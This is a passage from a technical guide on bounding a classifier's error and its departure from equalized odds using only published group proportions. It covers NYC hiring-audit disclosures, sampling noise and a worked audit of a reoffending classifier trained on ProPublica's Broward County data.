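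Sometimes linked records exist only for people who are unlikely to be typical, such as one hospital's patients. Tabri (2026), in *Sharp Fréchet-Hoeffding Bounds under Selectively Incomplete Observation*, proves that such records never widen the bounds, however the people in them were selected. In effect, the people with records form one subgroup and everyone else forms another.

Suppose records exist for 40 of every 100 people in Left, with 15 correct positive predictions, 3 misses and 5 false alarms. By subtraction, the other 60 people include 12 positives and 30 positive predictions, so between 0 and 12 of them are positive and predicted positive. That puts t between 15% and 27%, and Left's error between 26% and 50%. Tabri's result covers whole populations and does not account for sampling error.

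Records that show only one of the two outcomes can also narrow the bounds, because we can find the missing totals by subtraction. In one of Tabri's examples, no record shows both outcomes, yet the range for a joint probability narrows from 0–50% to 30–50%.

### Cost, disclosure and assumptions

The next table compares the options for Left, using the figures from the examples above.

| What the auditor adds | Left's error | Who needs linked records | What the auditor relies on |
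|---|---|---|---|
| Precision for each group | 30% | the owner | an honest figure |
| Random sample of 200 | about 25% to 35% | the auditor, for 200 people | a truly random sample |
| Records for an untypical 40% | 26% to 50% | the auditor, for 40% of the group | accurate records |
| No worse than chance | 20% to 50% | nobody | an assumption that totals cannot test |
| Total error of 30% | 20% to 60% | the owner | an honest figure |
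| Finer groups | depends on the split | nobody | matching definitions of the subgroups |

Precision or accuracy for each group is very easy to publish and reveals little about individuals if the groups are large. But the classifier's owner can calculate it only with the true labels of at least some people. An insurer that has never checked its predictions against diagnoses has no such figure to publish. Owners who have the data don't always publish enough of it. *The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments* (2019) reports that 823 of 2,456 published results, about a third, could not be checked because their papers didn't include enough information to reconstruct the confusion matrix.

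A labelled sample doesn't depend on the owner's calculations, but someone has to pay for the diagnoses, and the auditor sees personal medical data. The owner also has to supply the predictions without influencing who is in the sample.

Of the sources of new data in the table, only finer groups require no linked records. A health agency can publish diabetes rates by state, age and sex, and the insurer can publish its predictions in the same form, without either seeing the other's files. The privacy risk rises as the groups shrink. If the insurer's figures show that it predicted diabetes for all three members of a subgroup, anyone who knows one of them learns that person's prediction.

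Combining these options can narrow the bounds more than using them separately. A total error of 30% puts Right's error between 0% and 40%. If the classifier is also no worse than chance in Left, Left's error is at most 50%, so Right's error must be at least 10% for the total to reach 30%.

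## Allowing for errors in the published proportions

The formulas treat π_g and p_g as exact figures about the same people. But a health agency and an insurer count different populations at different times, and they may define the condition differently or rely on samples. The resulting errors can make a perfect classifier appear to make mistakes, or hide the mistakes of a bad one.

### Different people, periods and labels

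The table shows the minimum error an auditor would calculate for an insurer that makes no mistakes. The figures are hypothetical, except for Alabama's official diabetes rate.

| What the official figure counts | Official share | Predicted share | Apparent minimum error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults in Alabama, though the insurer's members are healthier | 15.1% | 12% | 3.1% |
| New cases in one year, though the insurer predicts current illness | 0.5% | 5% | 4.5% |
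| Diagnosed cases, though the insurer also finds undiagnosed ones | 12% | 15% | 3% |

If the agency publishes rates by age and sex, the auditor can reduce the mismatch in the first row by reweighting those rates to match the age and sex mix of the insurer's members.

The second row covers the error of confusing incidence, the share of people who develop a condition in a given period, with prevalence, the share who have it now. If 0.5% of people develop a condition each year and live with it for ten years on average, about 5% have it at any time. For the Bing cancer searches, Sabato and Yom-Tov compared their rule with yearly incidence. If patients live with a cancer for five years, a rule that marked every current patient and nobody else would mark about five times as many people as develop the cancer in a year. Sabato and Yom-Tov would have dropped that rule as too inaccurate.

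In the third row, the formulas are still correct for the *recorded* label. If the recorded and actual labels differ for at most a share δ of a group, the errors measured against them differ by at most δ, because the two labels agree for everyone else. So if the minimum error against diagnosed diabetes is 5% and doctors have missed diabetes in 3% of the group, the error against actual diabetes is at least 2%.

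### What New York's hiring audits disclose

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools without a bias audit from the past year. For tools that select candidates, *§ 5-301 Bias Audit* in the Rules of the City of New York requires the auditor to calculate the share of applicants selected in each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. The auditor must also divide each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate to get the group's "impact ratio".

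The selection rates are predicted-label proportions, and the numbers of applicants give the weights. But the rule does not require true-label proportions, such as the share of each group that is qualified for the job. An auditor can't calculate the bounds on error without these figures, and they may not exist, since nobody observes how rejected applicants would have performed. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), whose company sells audit software, say in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* that they understand the city's choice of the impact ratio because it needs no true labels. They also warn that equal ratios do not show that a tool judges qualifications accurately. *Null Compliance* (2024) prefers the name "disparate impact audit" because these audits measure only that one kind of bias.

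For tools that give scores, the audit reports the share of each group above the median score. This is a predicted-label proportion only if the employer uses the median as its cutoff.

The published rates may not describe the employer that posts them. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) examined 116 audits in 44 reports. New York City's AI hiring law lets auditors pool data from several employers, and readers often could not tell how much came from the employer in question. Of the reports, 75% used data from actual hiring and 16% used test data, which sometimes consisted of scores from a random number generator. According to Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, the law does not specify where or when the data must be collected, and some published breakdowns suggest that the applicants were not from New York. An auditor also cannot assume that a regulator has checked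 the figures. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the State Comptroller found enforcement of the law "ineffective".

Adding up subtotals catches some errors. In the city's own illustrative example, the table by race has 408 Hispanic applicants, of whom the tool selected 204 (50%). The table by race and sex has 205 Hispanic men and 190 Hispanic women, of whom it selected 90 and 82, for a total of 172 out of 395 (43.5%). The 13 additional applicants in the first table cannot account for its 32 additional selections.

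### Missing and guessed group membership

The same example leaves out 250 applicants whose sex or race is unknown. If x people have no recorded group, Gerchick and colleagues bound a group's selection rate by supposing that all of them belong to it:

**selected / (applicants + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + x) / (applicants + x)**

In the city's example, the tool selected 170 of 390 black applicants, or 43.6%. Because the race of another 250 people is unknown, the actual rate could be from 26.6% to 65.6%. If the other groups' rates stay the same, the impact ratio, published as 0.84, could be between 0.51 and 1.27. The range would be narrower if the audit also included how many of the 250 the tool selected. If it selected 125, the rate for black applicants would be between 33.0% and 57.3%.

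Gerchick and colleagues found missing race or sex data in 83% of the audits. For 70% of the impact ratios they could test, the lower limit fell below 0.8, the level that US agencies use as a rule of thumb for discrimination. The share was 28% when they assumed people with missing data had the same demographic mix as everyone else.

Some organisations guess people's race from their names and addresses. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that New York's rules forbid this, so the audits exclude anyone who does not report their race. Where auditors do use guesses, they should use the same guesses for both the true-label and predicted-label proportions. Suppose a perfect classifier marks 30% of Left and 70% of Right, but the company guesses each person's region and is wrong for a fifth of the people in each. Its published predictions would be 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 70% = 38%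 for Left and 62% for Right. Comparing these with the official 30% and 70% gives a minimum error of 8% in each region. Assuming equalized odds gives a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%, when the actual rates are 100% and 0%.

If the official figures used the same guesses, both sets of proportions would be 38% and 62%, and the minimum error would correctly be zero. The bounds on total error are valid for any division of the population, including one based on guesses, but guessing makes real differences between groups look smaller. If the hypothetical insurer's figures for Alabama and Colorado mixed up a fifth of the members in this way, the minimum error would fall from 5% to 3%.

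Blurring also affects audits of online advertising. In *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann studied tests in which an auditor targets two ads at the same audience and compares who receives them. The platform reports only totals. They found that errors in guessing race can hide a real difference, and they corrected for this by estimating the error rates from people whose race is known. For Left and Right, an auditor who knows that a fifth of the guesses are wrong can solve 0.8x + 0.2y = 38% and 0.2x + 0.8y = 62% to recover x = 30% and y = 70%.

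This correction fails if the guesses are wrong more often for people with positive predictions. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) gives a bound on the resulting bias, which depends on how much outcomes differ by actual group among people with the same estimated group probabilities.

### Rounded and withheld figures

Rounding to a whole percent can change each proportion by up to half a percentage point, so it can change the gap between them by up to a full point. That hardly matters for Left, but it makes the figures useless for a disease that affects 0.1% of people.

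Agencies may also withhold small counts to protect privacy. In their study of cancer deaths, Sabato and Yom-Tov dropped states with missing data and rescaled the other weights, so their results describe only the remaining states. If the agency publishes a national total, the auditor can subtract the published states' counts from it and keep the missing states in the analysis as one group.

### Sampling noise in the minimum error

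Suppose 30% of a group is truly positive and a perfect classifier marks exactly those people. An agency estimates π from a sample of 100 people, and the company reports p for a different 100. If one sample contains 27 positives and the other 33, the apparent minimum error is 6%. For samples of n people, the difference between the two estimates has a standard deviation of

**s = √[(π(1 − π) + p(1 − p)) / n]**

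Here s is 6.5 percentage points. The average size of a normally distributed deviation is about 0.8 times its standard deviation, so a classifier that makes no errors will have an apparent minimum error of about 5.2% on average. The next table shows the average estimated gap when π is 30% and p is 30% or higher.

| Actual gap, in percentage points | Samples of 100 | Samples of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
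| 0 | 5.2 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 6.7 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 10.4 | 10.0 |
| 20 | 20.0 | 20.0 |

Averaging over many groups does not remove the bias, because taking the absolute value makes every deviation positive. With 50 equal groups of this kind, the deviations nearly cancel, but their absolute values average about 5.2 points. Combining the groups into two samples of 5,000 would reduce the apparent minimum to 0.7%. Splitting a population never weakens the bounds when the proportions are exact, but it adds noise when they are estimated from samples.

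Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, similarly prove that common measures of how much a classifier's performance varies between groups exaggerate the differences, especially when some groups are small. In census income data, the usual methods found statistically significant differences that disappeared after correction. Bootstrapping does not fix this, because resampling adds more noise to estimates that are already too high.

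A similar correction for the variance works here. On average, the squared estimated gap equals the squared actual gap plus s², so the auditor can subtract s² from each squared estimated gap and average the results over the groups. If the average is close to zero, noise could explain the estimated gaps.

An auditor with data from an earlier year can also estimate a lower bound on the total error without this bias. The auditor uses the earlier data to find whether p_g was above or below π_g in each group, then adds up the sizes of the new gaps, counting a gap as negative if its direction has changed. Noise cancels across groups, and the expected total never exceeds the actual minimum error, because a number is never larger than its absolute value. For the 50 groups above, the expected total is zero, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points.

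### Counting the same people

The perfect classifier would have an apparent minimum error of zero if both proportions described the same 100 people. For any other classifier, the gap between the two proportions couldn't exceed the actual error in the sample, just as in a whole population.

The insurer and the health agency can agree on a list of members and each publish its own totals for that list, without anyone linking individual predictions to diagnoses. Sampling still affects the estimate. If the classifier is wrong about 10% of people in the population, with equally many mistakes of each type, the true-label and predicted-label proportions are equal there, and the minimum error they imply is zero. In a sample of 100, the two proportions differ by about 2.5 points on average. The bound computed from the sample is still valid for the people on the list.

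### Intervals in place of exact proportions

When the proportions are uncertain, the auditor can give each one a range. If π_g lies between π_low and π_high, and p_g between p_low and p_high, then

**minimum error in group g = max(0, π_low − p_high, p_low − π_high)**

A group's minimum error is zero whenever the ranges for its true-label and predicted-label proportions overlap. If each of the four proportions for Left and Right could be off by up to 2 percentage points, Left's error is between 16% and 84% and Right's is between 0% and 64%. The range for the total error widens from 10–70% to 8–74%.

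A linear program can handle more labels. Its unknowns are the cells of each group's table, and its constraints keep each row and column total within the permitted range. If the weights are uncertain too, the auditor can express every cell as a share of the whole population.

Assuming equalized odds makes this harder, because the program would have to multiply unknown error rates by unknown base rates. With two labels, the auditor can avoid this multiplication. Each group's possible base rates and prediction rates form a rectangle when plotted against each other, and shared error rates exist if a single line, staying between 0% and 100%, passes through every rectangle. A rising line passes through a rectangle if its height at π_high is at least p_low and its height at π_low is at most p_high. For a falling line, the auditor swaps π_low and π_high. Both sets of conditions are linear, so two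 linear programs, one for each direction, give the answer.

### Confidence intervals for bounds

When the proportions come from samples, the auditor can use confidence limits as the ends of these ranges. With many groups, the usual 95% limits are too narrow. An audit of 50 states has 100 proportions, and about five of their 95% intervals would miss the true value. For all 100 intervals to contain their true values at least 95% of the time, each needs a confidence level of 99.95%, which means extending about 3.5 standard errors on either side instead of 2.

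Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, developed a less cautious method for a single quantity that the data only bound. The true error rate can't be near both ends of a wide range at once, so an interval that contains it 95% of the time needs less of a margin than one that contains the entire range. If L and U are the estimated bounds, the interval runs from L − c · se_L to U + c · se_U, where se_L and se_U are the standard errors of the bounds and c solves

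Φ(c + (U − L) / max(se_L, se_U)) − Φ(−c) = 0.95

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The value of c falls from 1.96 when the bounds coincide to 1.645 when they are far apart. If Left's two proportions come from separate samples of 1,000 people, both standard errors are 2.1 points, and the interval for Left's error is 16.5% to 83.5%. Using 1.96 would give 15.8% to 84.2%. Stoye (2009) showed that the method relies on a restrictive assumption when the bounds may be very close together, and proposed alternatives.

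The lower bound needs care when π and p are nearly equal, as in Right, because the estimate of |π − p| is biased upward and far from normally distributed. A simple solution is to calculate a confidence interval for p − π before taking the absolute value, and to report a minimum error of zero if that interval includes zero. *Intersection Bounds* (Chernozhukov, Lee and Rosen, 2013) gives more general methods for bounds that are the largest or smallest of several estimates.

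### How input errors affect DCP

Sabato and Yom-Tov claim that if the inputs fit a population distribution within ε of the true one, the calculated DCP is within ε of its true value. They also claim that if each group's weight is accurate to within ε, DCP is off by at most ε times the number of groups. They give no proof of either claim.

The claim about weights is correct. For any fixed baseline and error rates, DCP is a weighted average of numbers between 0 and 1, so it can't change by more than the sum of the absolute changes in the weights. Since the weights add up to 1, the increases equal the decreases, and the limit is half that sum. With 50 states and weights accurate to 0.1 percentage points, DCP can be off by at most 2.5 percentage points.

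The general claim is false under the usual measures of distance between distributions. Suppose there are ten equally large states where no one's true label is positive, and the classifier marks 10% of people in each as positive. The actual DCP is zero. If one state's count is missing and the auditor enters zero, the data are wrong about the predictions for 1% of the population. With a baseline of 10%, everyone in that state would have to deviate, which is 10% of the population. With a baseline of 0%, a tenth of the people in the other nine states would have to deviate, which is 9% of the population. The calculated DCP is therefore 9%, nine times the share of people with a wrong entry.

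The auditor should recalculate the minimum DCP for many combinations of inputs within their ranges, rather than adding and subtracting ε. The lowest result shows how much of the apparent departure from equalized odds the errors could explain, though the search may miss a lower value.

### Distinguishing a real violation from noise

Sabato and Yom-Tov note that if the same error rates cannot fit every group's proportions, the proportions may be inaccurate and the classifier may still be fair. An auditor can test this by finding the smallest error in the proportions that would make equalized odds possible.

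In the hypothetical insurer's case, if the classifier had the same true and false positive rates in Alabama and Colorado, the proportions would imply a true positive rate of −31.7%, which is impossible. The states could still share the same rates if all four proportions were off by 1.1 points in the right directions, so figures rounded to the nearest 5% could not show that the rates differ. But if the insurer's own counts are exact, both diabetes rates would have to be off by 5 points. Diabetes would then be more common among members in Colorado than in Alabama, the reverse of the official pattern.

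For sampling error, it is better to test the numerator of the formula for the true positive rate than the rate itself, which involves dividing by a small difference in base rates. With Colorado as group 1 and Alabama as group 2, the numerator is

(1 − π₁)p₂ − (1 − π₂)p₁ = 0.916 × 0.101 − 0.849 × 0.134 = −0.021

If the diabetes rates are exact and each prediction rate comes from a sample of n members, the standard error of the result is about 0.4/√n. The result is then 1.1 standard errors below zero for samples of 400, which could easily be chance, and 5.3 below for samples of 10,000.

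With more groups, the auditor can divide each group's distance from the best-fitting line by its standard error, square the results and add them up. The squared standard error is the sampling variance of p_g plus (TPR − FPR)² times that of π_g, if the two proportions come from separate samples. Under equalized odds, the total should be close to the number of groups minus 2. For 50 states, a total above about 65 would occur by chance 5% of the time.

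The auditor can also simulate data for a classifier that has the best-fitting shared rates in every group, using the actual sample sizes, and calculate the minimum DCP each time. A reported minimum of 2% is weak evidence that the groups' rates differ if the simulations usually produce 2% too. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, recommends publishing such a baseline beside every audit result. In Tomar's tests, hiding some people's race and sex changed which method an audit recommended for reducing unfairness in 37.3% of comparisons. The recommendation changed more often, in 53.8% of comparisons, when the audit was rerun with complete data, a new random seed and a new sample.

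Larger samples reduce noise but not a mismatch between sources. If the same states stay off the line year after year, chance is an unlikely explanation. The cause could be unequal error rates or official figures that describe different people, and the auditor needs both proportions for the same list of members to tell which.

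## A worked audit with two groups: predicting reoffending in Broward County

Records of criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, provide both proportions for the same people and enough information to check the bounds against each group's actual error. The data come from the news organisation ProPublica's 2016 investigation, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. COMPAS is a commercial program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. ProPublica counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, so the label misses crimes that led to no arrest.

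ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS wrongly rated 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. This audit examines a different classifier, a logistic regression that Sabato and Yom-Tov trained on ProPublica's data. Logistic regression is a standard model that turns a weighted sum of a person's characteristics into a probability.

| | African-American | Caucasian |
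|---|---|---|
| Weight, w | 59.01% | 40.99% |
| Reoffended, π | 54.57% | 37.96% |
| Predicted to reoffend, p | 51.56% | 28.15% |

These percentages fit a test set of 1,742 people. Of 1,028 African-American defendants, 561 reoffended and the classifier predicted that 530 would. Of 714 Caucasian defendants, 271 reoffended and the classifier predicted that 201 would. Some of the calculations below use these counts to avoid rounding errors.

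### Bounds from the proportions

Among African-American defendants, the base rate (54.57%) and the share predicted positive (51.56%) add up to 106.13%, so between 6.13% and 51.56% of the group both reoffended and had a positive prediction. Dividing these bounds by the base rate gives a true positive rate between 11.2% and 94.5%. Among Caucasian defendants, the joint share is between 0% and 28.15%. Dividing by their base rate of 37.96% gives a true positive rate between 0% and 74.2%.

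| Quantity | African-American | Caucasian |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 3.0% to 93.9% | 9.8% to 66.1% |
| True positive rate | 11.2% to 94.5% | 0% to 74.2% |
| False positive rate | 0% to 100% | 0% to 45.4% |

Weighting the group errors gives the bounds on total error:

- minimum: 0.5901 × 3.01% + 0.4099 × 9.81% = **5.8%**
- maximum: 0.5901 × 93.87% + 0.4099 × 66.11% = **82.5%**

The classifier predicted too few reoffenders in both groups, so missed reoffenders outnumber false positives by 31 among African-American defendants and by 70 among Caucasian defendants. The classifier must have missed at least 70 of the 271 Caucasian reoffenders, or 25.8%. But the two groups' ranges overlap on all three measures, so the auditor cannot tell which group has the higher rate on any of them.

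If the auditor assumes that the classifier does no worse than chance in either group, the maximum total error falls from 82.5% to 47.8%.

### Testing for equal error rates

The prediction rates differ by 23.41 percentage points and the base rates by only 16.61, which already rules out equalized odds. Solving for shared error rates gives the same answer:

- TPR − FPR = 23.41 / 16.61 = 1.409
- FPR = 0.2815 − 1.409 × 0.3796 = **−25%**
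- TPR = −0.25 + 1.41 = **116%**

Both rates are impossible. If the proportions are accurate, the classifier's false positive rate, true positive rate or both must differ between the groups.

This conclusion would change, and equalized odds would become possible, if all four proportions were off by 2.4 points in the right directions. If the prediction counts are exact, both base rates would have to be off by 5.3 points in opposite directions. ProPublica matched risk scores to criminal records by name and date of birth and found wrong matches in 3.75% of a random sample of 400 cases. Mistakes at that rate could explain the result only if they were split very unevenly between the two groups.

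If the auditor wants to draw conclusions about future defendants, chance is another possible explanation for the result. The numerator of the formula for the false positive rate is 0.5457 × 0.2815 − 0.3796 × 0.5156 = −0.042, and its standard error is at most 0.015 if the classifier does no worse than chance in either group. The numerator is then at least 2.8 standard errors below zero, which is strong evidence, but not proof, that the result isn't due to chance.

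### A mistake in ProPublica's data

Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica's file also includes too many reoffenders. ProPublica collected criminal records up to April 1, 2016, so it could follow people for two years only if they received their COMPAS score by April 1, 2014. It applied that cutoff to people who did not reoffend, but kept 998 people who were scored after it and did reoffend. Removing them lowers the file's two-year reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2% overall, from 51% to 43% for black defendants, and from 39% to 30% for white defendants.

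The base rates in the audit are close to the inflated ones, so the same mistake probably affects them. The calculations are still correct for the people in the test set, because the extra reoffenders are real people with real predictions. But the minimum error may not apply to Broward County's defendants in general.

This mistake has less effect on the finding of unequal error rates. Adding reoffenders to a group doesn't change its false positive rate, and changes its true positive rate only if the classifier flags them at a different rate from other reoffenders. Barenstein found that COMPAS gave medium or high scores to 62% of the extra reoffenders and 63% of the others. The logistic regression may behave similarly, though Barenstein did not test it.

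Correcting only one of the two proportions would be worse than correcting neither. An auditor who compared the corrected 43% with the classifier's 51.56% would conclude that false positives outnumber misses among African-American defendants, but the test set has more misses than false positives for this group.

### The smallest departure from equal error rates

We can calculate the minimum DCP by hand, starting from the solution with the lowest error. In that solution, the classifier makes no false positives and misses 31 of 561 African-American reoffenders (5.5%) and 70 of 271 Caucasian reoffenders (25.8%). With the African-American rate as the baseline, the share of Caucasian reoffenders who must deviate is

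(0.2583 − 0.0553) / (1 − 0.0553) = 21.5%

This is about 58 people, or 3.34% of the 1,742 defendants. Sabato and Yom-Tov's algorithm finds no classifier with these proportions and a smaller DCP. As with the plain income classifier, the same solution minimizes both error and DCP, so β makes no difference.

### The actual errors

The classifier's actual error was **33.93%**, 5.9 times its minimum, and its DCP was **10.44%**, 3.1 times its minimum. The classifier made 591 wrong predictions. Since misses outnumber false positives by 101, there were 346 misses and 245 false positives.

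Sabato and Yom-Tov do not publish the error rates for each group, but only two sets of whole-number tables match all their figures.

| African-American / Caucasian | First possibility | Second possibility |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 66.1% / 42.4% | 61.1% / 52.8% |
| False positive rate | 34.0% / 19.4% | 40.0% / 13.1% |

Either way, the classifier wrongly predicted reoffending for a larger share of the African-American defendants who did not reoffend, and it correctly identified a larger share of the African-American reoffenders. In *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*, Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2016) trained a similar logistic regression on ProPublica's data and got results close to the first possibility. Their model's true positive rates were 69% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, and its false positive rates were 35% and 17%. We could not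 have determined the direction of these differences from the original four proportions.

### Adding the overall error

Suppose the classifier's owner had published the overall error of 33.93% but not the error in each group. The auditor could work out that the classifier correctly identified 832 − 346 = 486 reoffenders across both groups. At most 201 of them can be Caucasian, because the classifier made only 201 positive predictions for that group, so at least 285 must be African-American, and all 486 may be. That narrows the African-American true positive rate to between 285/561 and 486/561, or 50.8% to 86.6%. The Caucasian range stays at 0% to 74.2%.

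The next table also shows what happens if the auditor assumes that the classifier does no worse than chance in either group.

| | With the overall error | Also no worse than chance |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate, African-American | 50.8% to 86.6% | 51.6% to 73.0% |
| True positive rate, Caucasian | 0% to 74.2% | 28.2% to 72.6% |
| False positive rate, African-American | 9.4% to 52.5% | 25.8% to 51.6% |
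| False positive rate, Caucasian | 0% to 45.4% | 1.0% to 28.2% |
| Minimum DCP | 9.0% | 9.0% |

Knowing the overall error raises the minimum DCP from 3.34% to 9.0%, close to the actual 10.44%, but does not narrow the Caucasian ranges. It fixes the total number of correct positive predictions, so more of them in one group means fewer in the other. The classifier comes closest to equalized odds if both groups have a false positive rate of 26.9%. In that case, it identifies 72.1% of African-American reoffenders but only 30.2% of Caucasian ones.

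If the auditor also makes the assumption, the African-American false positive rate could be anywhere from 2.4 percentage points lower than the Caucasian rate to 50.6 points higher. The auditor still can't prove that it is higher, but can now rule out that it is much lower.

### The reweighted classifier

Sabato and Yom-Tov also trained a version with reoffenders weighted 1.1 times as heavily as other people, so it predicted reoffending more often.

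| | Plain | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted to reoffend, African-American / Caucasian | 51.56% / 28.15% | 57.30% / 32.91% |
| Minimum error | 5.80% | 3.67% |
| Actual error | 33.93% | 33.98% |
| Minimum DCP | 3.34% | 3.59% |
| Actual DCP | 10.44% | 10.91% |
| Missed reoffenders | 346 | 300 |
| False positives | 245 | 292 |

The minimum error fell by more than a third, but the classifier did not become more accurate. Reweighting replaced 46 false negatives with 47 false positives. This made the two types of mistake nearly equal in number, so more of them cancel out in the proportions.

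Equalized odds is still impossible, because it would require a false positive rate of −23% and a true positive rate of 124%. But now β affects the solution, since the classifier predicts 28 too many reoffenders among African-American defendants and 36 too few among Caucasian defendants. The lowest-error solution has only those 64 mistakes, so its error and DCP are both 3.67%.

The other solution gives Caucasian defendants the same false positive rate as African-American defendants, 6.0%. This adds about 27 false positives and, to keep the number of positive predictions the same, about 27 misses. DCP falls to 3.59%, but the error rises to 6.72%. Based on these figures, this solution has the lower discrepancy only when β is above about 0.974, where DCP has at least 37 times the weight of error. Sabato and Yom-Tov report the switch between 0.98 and 0.99. The two solutions are almost tied in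 this range, so the algorithm's tolerance could explain the difference.

### Wording the findings

Manski criticises policy analysts for reporting exact figures that rest on fragile assumptions. An audit report can avoid this by separating its findings according to what they depend on. For the plain classifier, it could say:

| Basis | Wording |
|---|---|
| Proved, if the proportions are accurate | "The classifier does not have the same error rates for African-American and Caucasian defendants. It missed at least 25.8% of the Caucasian defendants who had a new arrest within two years." |
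| Bounded by the proportions | "The classifier was wrong about between 5.8% and 82.5% of defendants. Its departure from equal error rates, measured by DCP, is at least 3.34%." |
| Dependent on the owner's figure | "If the overall error is 33.93%, as the owner reports, the classifier identified between 50.8% and 86.6% of African-American reoffenders, and its DCP is at least 9.0%." |
| Dependent on an assumption | "If the classifier does no worse than chance in either group, it was wrong about at most 47.8% of defendants. The proportions cannot test this assumption." |

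The auditor may not write the following three sentences on the basis of the proportions alone.

The minimum error of 5.8% means the classifier's accuracy can be at most about 94%, but this is not an estimate of its accuracy. The classifier would reach that limit only if it made no false positives, and its actual accuracy was 66%.

**"The classifier is biased against African-American defendants."** The proportions show that the error rates differ between the groups, but not which group has the higher false positive rate. Even with each group's error rates, the auditor would have to define "biased". *An algorithm for removing sensitive information* (Johndrow and Lum, 2017) reports that ProPublica called COMPAS biased because its false positive rates were unequal. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that its predictions were equally accurate for both groups and that this was the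 right test.

The 3.34% is a minimum for the DCP, not the share of defendants whom the classifier treats unfairly. The actual DCP was three times as high. The minimum comes from a hypothetical solution in which everyone who deviates is a Caucasian reoffender whom the classifier missed. These people would have benefited from the mistake if a court had used the prediction to decide whom to release.
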